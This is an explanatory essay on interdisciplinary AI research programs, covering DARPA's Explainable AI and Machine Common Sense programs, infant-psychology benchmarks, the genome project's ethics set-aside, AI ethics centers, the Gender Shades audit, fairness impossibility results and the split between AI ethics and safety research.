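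The first of these gaps was already closing when the workshop met, with little help from research on animals. In March 2025, Google DeepMind had presented Gemini Robotics, a model built on its general-purpose Gemini model. Robot arms using it folded origami and packed a snack into a bag. The model was not made by copying brain circuits, and its abilities were still far from a beaver's range of skills.

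Neuroscience has found an unexpected use in the effort to understand AI models from the inside. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell, asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They trained a program to rebuild small patches of photographs from a stock of basic patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once:

$$\text{cost} = \Big\|x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

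Here x is the patch, φ are the patterns, a is how much of each pattern the program uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The patterns it learned looked like edges, much like those the cells respond to. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have used close relatives of this method, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the internal signals of language models into patterns. Many of these patterns correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular city or a kind of programming error. Statisticians and engineers were developing similar mathematics in the 1990s, so AI researchers might have arrived at it anyway, but the papers on language models cite Olshausen and Field.

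The brain's clearest advantage over AI is its energy use. Zador and colleagues put the electricity used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain runs on about 20 watts and would need some 5,700 years to use that much. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, since millions of people can share one trained model and evolution had already done much of the brain's learning. When Harvard set up an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested that its directors limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb to force researchers to learn from biology, but they did not take his advice.

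## Contract programs that test several disciplines' work together

The Human Brain Project eventually required scientists and engineers to specify its tools together. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, sets the goals itself and tests what each team delivers. It hired psychologists alongside machine learning researchers for two programs, Explainable AI (2017–2021) and Machine Common Sense (2019–2024).

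### How DARPA runs a program

One manager runs each program, usually a scientist or engineer who works at DARPA for a few years. To get a program approved, the manager answers questions written by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. They cover what the researchers are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, and which "midterm and final exams" will test whether it worked. The manager then publishes a call for proposals, hires university and company teams on contract, and brings in a separate organization to evaluate the teams' work.

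This method had worked well in speech recognition. From the late 1980s, a government institute scored DARPA's speech teams on the same recordings by counting the words each system got wrong, and error rates fell steadily. There is no equally obvious way to score an explanation. Before the Explainable AI program could test its teams, someone had to work out what a good explanation does for the person who receives it, which is a question for psychologists.

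### What the Explainable AI teams built

The program manager, David Gunning, wanted to help people who depend on AI systems but aren't AI experts, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags a video or an operator who sends out a drone. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), he asked for 8 to 12 teams, each with a machine learning group and a group from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Each team would get about $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA hired 11 teams, which would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years at those rates. It also hired one team to study the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory became the evaluator.

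Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes three strategies the teams tried. Some teams changed neural networks so that people could interpret their parts. A team led by Raytheon BBN linked individual units of the network to concepts, so that its system could explain that a picture showed a bicycle because it contained two wheels and handlebars. Other teams, such as one at the University of Texas at Dallas, used models with a readable structure from the start. A third group left the model unchanged and experimented on it. Charles River Analytics, for example, added and removed concepts one at a time and recorded how the output changed.

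Rutgers University explained a model by choosing examples from its training data, using a theory of how people teach:

$$P(\text{examples shown}) \propto P(\text{learner infers the right answer} \mid \text{examples shown})$$

The Rutgers group's method models a teacher who shows each set of examples in proportion to how likely it is to lead the learner to the right answer. If three sets have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 1.8, the teacher shows the first half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time. With GE Healthcare, the group used this method to show radiologists how a program recognized a collapsed lung. According to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could predict the condition itself, which suggests they had learned something about the program and were not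 just reading the X-rays. One team produced this result by combining theory from cognitive science with models from machine learning.

Gunning had expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain. But a Berkeley group found that an explanation method could also make a model more accurate. The group used the method to check whether an image classifier relied on the right part of a picture, and this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

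### How the psychologists measured explanations

Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team. Its members reviewed what philosophers and psychologists knew about explanation and drew up a model of the process. In this model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning the user's idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user do the task and know when to trust the system. The team proposed a separate measure for each step:

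| Measure | What the experimenters check |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance |
| Satisfaction | Whether users rate it as complete, useful and accurate |
| Mental model | Whether users can predict what the system will do in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether users do the job better |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

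The measures can give conflicting results. A colorful heat map might please users without helping them predict anything, and an explanation that makes people trust a faulty system more would be harmful. A computer scientist who asked users only whether they liked an explanation would miss both problems.

The teams' studies compared up to four conditions. Participants used the new system with explanations, without them, or with only partial explanations, while a control group used a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing the version without explanations to the control system shows whether making a model explainable reduced its performance.

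About 12,700 people took part in studies over four years, some 10,800 on their own, often online, and 1,900 with a researcher to guide them. Turek, who took over the program from Gunning in 2019, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

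### What the program's managers said had failed

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), lists several things that did not go as planned. Vorm led the evaluation and the others managed or advised the program, so this is a funder's own review, but the admissions are useful.

The original plan was for all the teams to finish on common problems, but the managers dropped it because they thought it more valuable to try many approaches on many kinds of problem. The evaluators instead scored the design of each team's user study, including its choice of participants, hypothesis and analysis. This change had a serious drawback, since no one could then rank the methods or combine the results of 12,700 participants into one estimate of how much explanations help. The scoring did make computer scientists run experiments to psychologists' standards,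 which is a modest but real kind of integration.

The only team devoted entirely to psychology was also supposed to turn its theory into a computer model that would predict which explanations would work. This proved "a bridge too far", and the team delivered descriptions and diagrams instead. These shaped the user studies, but there is little sign that they changed the algorithms.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues also write that the most effective teams combined computer science with human-computer interaction or experimental psychology, but give no figures to support this. They add that researchers tended to stay within one field and often had to be pushed to work across fields, even though the DARPA contract required this pairing.

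### From explanations to a procedure at Oregon State

One team, at Oregon State University, ran a series of studies that changed its view of what an explanation is for. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarize them in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. In the first, 124 people watched a program play a simple game in which it chose which of four areas its tank would attack. One group got no explanation. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the program's choice. A third saw bars showing how many points of each type the program predicted for each option, and a fourth saw both.

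The participants guessed the program's move at 14 points, and those given explanations saw them after each guess. At the end, participants wrote down how they thought the program worked. Only the group with both explanations described it significantly better than the group with none. The bars helped more than the maps with guessing moves, but the results varied greatly between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

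The researchers suspected that people could not understand a program clearly if it had no clear model of its own game. They built a new program that planned ahead, and showed 11 students the tree of moves it had considered. Another 11 saw only its immediate options. The first group made 48 comments about the program's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the second group. The study was small and counted comments without checking how many were correct.

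By then the team had noticed that people were spending much of their effort working out how to study the program, so it adapted the "after-action review", which the US Army had developed in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise. In the team's version, a participant predicts what will happen in the next few rounds and watches them. The participant then describes what happened, explains why, and suggests what the program should do differently.

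In the final experiment, all the participants saw the same explanations and looked for ten real faults in the program's reasoning, but only some followed the review. Those who did filed 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. Because the extra reports could have been guesses, the researchers also measured recall (the share of the ten faults that a person found) and precision (the share of a person's reports that were real faults). The review group did significantly better on both. In their full account, Roli Khanna and colleagues reported that the review made people almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

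This is one of the program's most convincing results, and it needed no new machine learning. But no participants followed the review process without also getting explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using explanations is a form of learning, and that people need a process for it, as students do.

### Infant experiments as tests for AI

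DARPA announced Machine Common Sense in October 2018 as part of a $2 billion AI campaign, according to Route Fifty's *Can common sense be built into AI?* (2018). Gunning started this program too. One branch worked on answering written questions about everyday situations, which large language models soon learned to do from text. The other aimed to give machines the common sense of a baby, who knows before learning to speak that objects still exist when out of sight and that people act for reasons. Developmental psychologists joined the teams that built the AI systems, and other psychologists wrote the tests.

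*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced one set of tests, which includes a version of a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right, and then Woodward swapped the toys. Babies look longer at things that surprise them, and they looked longer when the hand went to the same place for the bear than when it went to the new place for the ball. This suggests that they thought the person wanted the ball.

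In the benchmark, a simple shape moves around a maze-like grid seen from above. A computer processes eight videos in which the shape goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the computer is tested on two endings. In one, the shape goes to its usual object in the new place, and in the other it takes its usual path to the wrong object. The second ending looks more like the earlier videos, so a system that only matches patterns will make smaller prediction errors on it. The benchmark uses the size of these errors in place of how long a baby looks.

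Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave the same videos to 11-month-old babies over Zoom and to three neural networks. In the main experiment, 58 babies completed 288 sessions across six tasks. One network expected the shape to return to the same place, which is the mistake the test was designed to catch, and the other two had no clear expectation. To compare machines with babies across all the tasks, the researchers used the root mean squared error:

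$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k - b_k)^2}$$

Here m is the machine's surprise at the unexpected ending of task k, and b is the babies' surprise. Both are on a standardized scale where 0 means equal surprise at both endings. A perfect match between m and b would score 0.

| Compared with the babies | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Network that predicts the next video frame | 0.297 |
| Network that predicts the next move from the sequence of earlier ones | 0.319 |
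| Network that predicts the next move from separate moments | 0.492 |
| Blank baseline that is never more surprised by one ending than the other | 0.143 |

All three networks resembled babies less than the blank baseline did, but the babies' own reactions were weak. The baseline's m is always 0, so its RMSE is the typical size of b, which means the babies' average reactions were only about 0.14 standard deviations from neutral. They showed clear surprise in just two of the six tasks, the one with the swapped objects and one in which a shape took a needless detour. They showed no reliable preference in the other four, including one in which a shape fetched a key it no longer needed.

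The 11-month-olds therefore did not show all the abilities the benchmark tested, although earlier experiments had found most of them in babies. The researchers suggest that some of the animations confused the babies because, for example, they had never handled the key. This finding required a test that both babies and machines could take, and it is as useful to developmental psychology as to AI.

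A second group of evaluators tested knowledge of objects, places and agents in simulated 3D rooms. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of whether an AI notices when a moving object briefly vanishes. The scenes vary in which of three ways the object moves, whether the scene is possible, whether there are screens that can hide the object, and whether the object is familiar. This gives 24 kinds of scene, so the evaluators can see which feature causes a failure. The AI systems did worse on possible scenes when screens sometimes hid the object, and worse when someone tossed it than when it slid. All of them too often judged normal scenes impossible, a bias that would have been hidden by the single total score most AI benchmarks gave at the time.

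### How later models have done

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a model that assumes from the start that agents have preferences and plan efficient routes. Suppose it assumes that an agent choosing between a blue object and a red one picks its favorite nine times in ten. If each object is equally likely to be the favorite at first, then after eight trips to the blue object the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1, that blue is the favorite. The model then gives a trip to the red object a probability of only 10%, wherever the two objects are. It was almost perfectly accurate on most of the benchmark's tasks. Stojnić and colleagues point out that such a model needs its agents and objects labeled, and a video doesn't come with those labels.

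In *IBM, MIT and Harvard release "Common Sense AI" dataset at ICML 2021*, IBM Research similarly concluded from a related test that a model must either learn a representation of how agents plan or start with one. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart made progress with the learning approach, training a neural network with no built-in planning that beat earlier networks on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks.

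Developers of today's leading models do not seem to have published scores on the benchmark. The nearest evidence comes from IntPhys, an older test with the same possible-or-impossible format. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that a model trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos scored 98% on it. On a harder version that Meta released a few months later, most models of the time did no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do today.

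### After the contracts ended

The Explainable AI program left a public toolkit of software and papers. The psychology team kept publishing on how to test AI systems with people until at least 2023, according to the list in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Members of the Oregon State group later questioned one of the program's main measures, which asks people to predict an AI's next move. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that this measure can mislead, because someone who names a move the AI rates almost as highly as its first choice has understood the AI well but gets no credit. They tried a different measure with 69 participants.

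The program had less effect on researchers outside it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by an outside group, reports that very few papers on explanation methods test them on people, and that those that do usually study a single method or use. It also calls for standard measures and experimental procedures, which DARPA's psychologists had spent four years trying to provide. User studies are probably rare because a good one takes months and skills that most machine learning groups lack, while a new method for highlighting pixels can be ready for publication in weeks. Once the contracts ended, nobody required user studies.

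Some of the most popular methods were also older than the program. Members of the Raytheon BBN team had released Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a network's answer, in October 2016, seven months before the program began. DARPA can therefore take some credit for developing such methods, but almost none for inventing them.

For Machine Common Sense, the evaluators put all their test scenes and tools online. In its publicity, DARPA (2022) highlighted robots that had learned in simulation to grasp objects and adapt to obstacles, which had less to do with infant psychology. The idea of testing AI with impossible events would have existed without the program. The French-led group behind IntPhys, which included the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux, released its first version in 2018, before the DARPA contracts began, and Moore and colleagues modeled part of their method on it.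 DARPA paid for the more laborious work that followed, including the 24 kinds of scene and the sessions with babies on Zoom.

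## AI ethics centers and money set aside for social questions

DARPA got computer scientists to run user studies by requiring them in contracts, but the requirement ended when the contracts did. A set-aside, which reserves a fixed share of a technical program's budget for its ethical, legal or social questions, can last much longer. The best-known one began with the Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, and it still awards funding every year.

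### The Human Genome Project's set-aside

In October 1988 James Watson, who led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) part of the Human Genome Project, unexpectedly told a press conference that some of the NIH genome budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The share started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, the other US partner, contributed 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. NIH's annual funding for this research rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*) and was $23.53 million in fiscal 2023 (ELSIhub, 2024).

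The money has supported thousands of articles and books, and some of the work changed what geneticists and doctors did. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen describe several cases from their time as directors of the program. In 1995 it became clear that most of the first human sequence would come from a single donor. The scientists saw little harm in this because they had removed the donor's name, but ethics researchers pointed out that someone might still identify the donor, and that the donor and their relatives could then face discrimination. The project wrote a new consent procedure and recruited more donors.

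The program also paid for seven studies on how to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene. A 1997 conference based its recommendations on these studies, and two medical colleges turned the recommendations into guidelines for doctors. Early work on discrimination contributed to a 2008 law that bars US health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people.

The cystic fibrosis guidelines are a reasonable example of a joint result, since they needed both geneticists and people who study how patients understand risk. The 2008 law is harder to credit to the program, because Congress had many other reasons to pass it. Boyer and McEwen also have a stake in the program's reputation, and Dolan works at a center the program funds.

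Critics have mostly complained that the program had little influence on the science. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson's later remark about it, "It kept us from being attacked." The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the program should have helped to steer genome research instead of studying its consequences, and that it could not be independent while it was part of the project. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* takes up this criticism and proposes a 5% set-aside for ethics in research on altering the climate, but with independent ethics researchers.

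A dispute in 1996 supports Kitcher's second point. The program's working group of outside experts advised on grants and developed policy proposals. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics, and its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". An outside evaluation then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and the panels that replaced them mainly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. The law protected the program's budget, which kept growing, but gave the people who spent it no authority over the project.

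Ethics researchers had more influence when they joined a scientific project early. From 2001 they helped design the HapMap Project, which compared DNA from several populations. They advised on which populations to include and how to name them, and insisted on consulting each community before anyone gave samples. The consultations slowed the work and frustrated some geneticists. Boyer and McEwen call it the first deliberate attempt to integrate the program fully into ongoing genome research, but also ask whether working so closely with scientists makes ethicists subordinate to the science.

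### Five approaches in AI

AI research had no single public project from which to take a percentage, so funders set up separate centers and grant programs.

| Program | Start | Money | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Announced December 2015 | £10 million over ten years | One center at Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley |
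| Harvard–MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | January 2017 | $26 million raised, about $23 million awarded by 2022 | Two university centers that also helped to choose outside grantees |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | March 2019 | Reported fundraising goal of $1 billion | A permanent institute that funds Stanford researchers |
| NSF–Amazon Fairness in AI | 2019 | Up to $20 million over three years, half from each | Ordinary research grants chosen by peer review |
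| UK Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, then Responsible AI UK | 2020 and 2023 | £33 million, then £31 million | A national hub with research groups at other universities |

The Leverhulme center had about £1 million a year, as much as the Gatsby Unit had each year in its first decade. Its two leaders were the philosopher Huw Price and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had been among Gatsby's first faculty. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists the heads of the partner groups as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Murray Shanahan and Stuart Russell.

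One of the center's clearest joint results is the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which programs had to find food in a simulated arena. Psychologists adapted the tasks from animal experiments, such as tests of whether a crow remembers food it can no longer see. Computer scientists built the arena and trained the programs. The approach resembles DARPA's use of infant experiments. For a time, it gave AI researchers tests that they had not designed around their own methods.

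Stanford's institute addressed Kitcher's first complaint with its Ethics and Society Review, which withholds grant money until applicants describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines reads these statements and can ask for changes before the research begins. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford reported that the panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These researchers needed the panel's approval to receive their grants, so their answers are probably biased in its favor. Even so, few ethics programs have comparable control over technical work.

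The British programs spread their money most widely. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems had a hub at Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London, and seven research groups that each studied one aspect of trust, such as security, responsibility or regulation. Southampton then also led Responsible AI UK, which kept the collaborations going but makes the two programs hard to judge separately.

### An outside evaluation of the Harvard–MIT initiative

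The Harvard–MIT initiative seems to be the only one of the five that paid outsiders to evaluate all of its work and published the result. Harvard Law School said the initiative aimed to bridge the gap between the humanities, the social sciences and computing. Most of the money came from Luminate, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who each gave $10 million. Launch announcements gave the total as $27 million, which differs from the evaluators' figure. This may be because the announcements included a fifth donor, Jim Pallotta, whom the evaluators leave out.

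Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), of the research firm Caribou Digital, studied the initiative by reading more than 200 documents, surveying grantees and holding 30 interviews. The initiative had supported 39 grantees and 42 projects. Its two host institutions, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, received $14.5 million, or about 62% of the money. Another $8.1 million went to 29 grants that the director and the hosts found mainly through their own contacts. Only $750,000 went through an open competition.

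The grantees produced more than 250 publications and over a dozen software products and other tools. One in four linked their work to a specific policy change, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts or better-quality information on platforms such as Google, Facebook and Twitter. Seven grantees, who received 6% of the money, reported no effects beyond their own outputs. Some projects continued after their grants ended. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology companies, used the initiative's money to get started and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant.

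Most of the projects mixed disciplines in their teams or at their events. But when the evaluators asked whether computer scientists and social scientists had come together as a community, the answers varied widely. One person said the unification "hasn't ended up with that galvanization". Etulain and colleagues advised future funders to start by defining a community's mission and deciding how to measure results.

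The evaluation has no comparison group, and the foundation that managed the initiative's money commissioned it. Most of the claims about policy come from the grantees. Face surveillance, for instance, also had many opponents with funding from elsewhere. The admission that some grantees had nothing to report and the mixed assessment of the initiative's main goal are more informative.

### Gender Shades

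The most famous result from the study of AI's social effects came out of the MIT Media Lab in the same period. As a student, Joy Buolamwini found that face-analysis software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask, as she told a US House committee (Buolamwini, 2019). She tested the problem systematically in her master's thesis, then published the best-known version of the work, *Gender Shades*, with Timnit Gebru, who was working at Microsoft Research (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018).

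Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the photographs that other researchers used to test face-analysis software. In one government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on all of those women and still score above 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru collected new photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. The table gives the share of each group that the services got wrong.

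| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs and at least 61% of each service's errors. The European photographs may have been generally better than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistently good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. This rules out photo quality as the main cause, but they note that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles that were rare in the services' training data.

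The audit meets the test for a joint result, though its mathematics is only counting. Its skin scale came from dermatology. The idea of examining race and sex in combination goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that courts missed discrimination against Black women by considering the two separately. If the audit had compared only women with men and darker skin with lighter skin, the highest error rate it found would have been 22.4% instead of 34.7%.

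When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of about 31% and 23%. This suggests that public criticism pushed the first three to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the year before, so they may have been improving too.

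According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM later stopped selling face-analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. Buolamwini founded the league, so this is a participant's account. The league also says that the companies promised to limit sales to the police after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and growing opposition to surveillance, so the audit was one cause among several.

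The Harvard–MIT initiative did not pay for the original audit. Buolamwini started the project in 2016 and had tested the services by May 2017, before the initiative announced its first grants in July. The paper's acknowledgments mention a dermatologist but no funder. The initiative's money reached the Media Lab while Buolamwini was there, so it could have helped with later work. The initiative's clearest contribution was to give such work an audience by supporting the series of meetings that grew into the conference where the paper appeared.

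### Why fairness criteria conflict

A second well-known result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that in a Florida county, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants who were not arrested again as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who were not arrested again. The company behind COMPAS replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, because around 60% of the defendants who received one in each group were arrested again.

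Within months, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that both sides could be right. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan independently proved a similar result. Chouldechova's version rests on one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the program misses. If p differs between two groups and the program has the same PPV and FNR for both, its FPR has to differ.

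In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 people in group B will reoffend. The program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Others flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The program could remove the gap by flagging 12 more innocent people in group B, which would raise its false positive rate to 20%. But then only 16 of the 32 people flagged in group B would reoffend, or 50%, compared with 80% of those flagged in group A. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

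Whether this counts as a joint result depends on how much credit goes to raising the question. The proof is a few lines of algebra that a statistician could do without help. But the definitions came from an argument between journalists, a company and people who study criminal justice, and without that argument nobody would have had a reason to compare them.

Psychologists who studied bias in school and employment tests had also proposed several definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 1971 Richard Darlington showed that some of them were incompatible. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell of Google brought this work to machine learning researchers' attention in 2019. A program that had brought test psychologists and computer scientists together ten years earlier might have saved researchers some time.

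None of the five programs paid for the two proofs, which are the most famous results in the field. Both proofs appeared in the autumn of 2016, when only the Leverhulme center existed, and it had just opened in another country. The lack of program funding is partly a selection effect, because the fame of results like these helped persuade funders to create the programs. A fairer test would look for joint results in a random sample of the programs' own projects, which the Harvard–MIT evaluators did not do.

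### Ethics teaching in computer science courses

Several universities have tried to teach ethics to computing students before they start doing research. In 2017 the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started a pilot of Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program. Philosophers in the program teach sessions within ordinary computing courses. A class on social networks, for example, might discuss what a company owes its users when false stories spread. Stanford and Toronto have similar programs.

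The evaluations are encouraging but rely mostly on students' self-reports. Diane Horton and colleagues at Toronto found that such sessions raised students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. Matthew Kopec and colleagues at Northeastern University reported in 2023 that students' moral attitudes improved and that they felt better prepared for ethical problems at work. Northeastern has no doctoral program in philosophy, so other universities could probably run such sessions without one.

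Students' confidence that they are prepared is weak evidence that they are, especially just after a class on the subject. A better evaluation would follow students into jobs and compare what they build, or at least whether they notice problems nobody has pointed out to them. This would take years and require a comparison group of students who never had the sessions, which is hard to find once a university has made the sessions part of its required courses.

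### Company money

Technology companies fund a good deal of research on the harm they might do. In 2019 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler warned in *Nature* that industry was trying to shape the science, morality and laws of AI, citing the NSF–Amazon program as his main example. The charge is that companies suppress criticism and influence which questions researchers ask. For example, a researcher who hopes for another grant may study how to make hiring software fairer without asking whether employers should use it.

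There is good evidence that large technology companies widely fund AI ethics researchers. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. Among professors whose funding they could trace, 58% of those who worked on AI ethics had received money from these companies, close to the rate of about half for all professors. They also compared the companies' strategy with that of the tobacco industry, which paid for research to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The comparison explains why people worry about this funding, but it isn't evidence that AI researchers have changed their conclusions.

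The best-documented case of pressure comes from inside a company. In December 2020 Gebru, who had moved to Google, lost her job there after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said she had resigned, and Gebru said Google had fired her. The conference that published *Gender Shades* suspended Google's sponsorship a few months later.

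Defenders of the NSF–Amazon program replied that Amazon had no part in choosing the projects, which went through the foundation's usual peer review. This addresses the concern about favoritism but not the one about agenda-setting, since Amazon had agreed to the subject before anyone applied. *Gender Shades* is better evidence that company money does not always prevent criticism, because Microsoft employed one of its two authors when the paper exposed flaws in Microsoft's product. But a single paper can't show how many other critical papers were never written.

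Avoiding company grants does not remove the dependence either. Luminate and Hoffman, who supplied most of the Harvard–MIT money, owed their wealth to technology companies, and Hoffman also helped to pay for Stanford's largest research grants. The genome program had a similar problem with public money, because the agency that funded the ethicists also ran the science. Trouble came when the program's working group claimed a voice in policy, but individual researchers went on publishing criticism. If AI programs follow the same pattern, funders should worry more about who can dismiss an advisory board than about disclosure in papers.

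### The divide between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers who study the harm AI might do are split between AI ethics, which mostly covers present harms such as discrimination, and AI safety, which mostly covers how to keep capable systems under control. Some ethics researchers regard talk of future catastrophe as a distraction from people AI is hurting now, while some safety researchers find calls for justice too vague to build into a system.

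Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 on either subject. They labeled a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and 609 papers (9.5%) matched both. When they linked coauthors in a network, 83.1% of the links joined people from the same side.

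If the two sides were about equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to side, roughly half of the links would join people from the same side, far below the 83.1% observed. Yet the two sides are not completely separate. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, so many people work on both subjects, or at least use both vocabularies.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Almost any co-author network depends on a few prolific people, so this result is weak evidence about ethics and safety in particular. A measure of distance is more convincing evidence of a real but moderate separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher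 on each side were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Co-authorship counts leave out people who read and use one another's work without writing together. The results also depend on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro (2026, *Whose Safety?*) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a narrower definition of safety that excluded general work on reliability and explanation. Their labels agreed closely with Roytburg and Miller's on ethics but not on safety. By their count, safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 and overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 that year.

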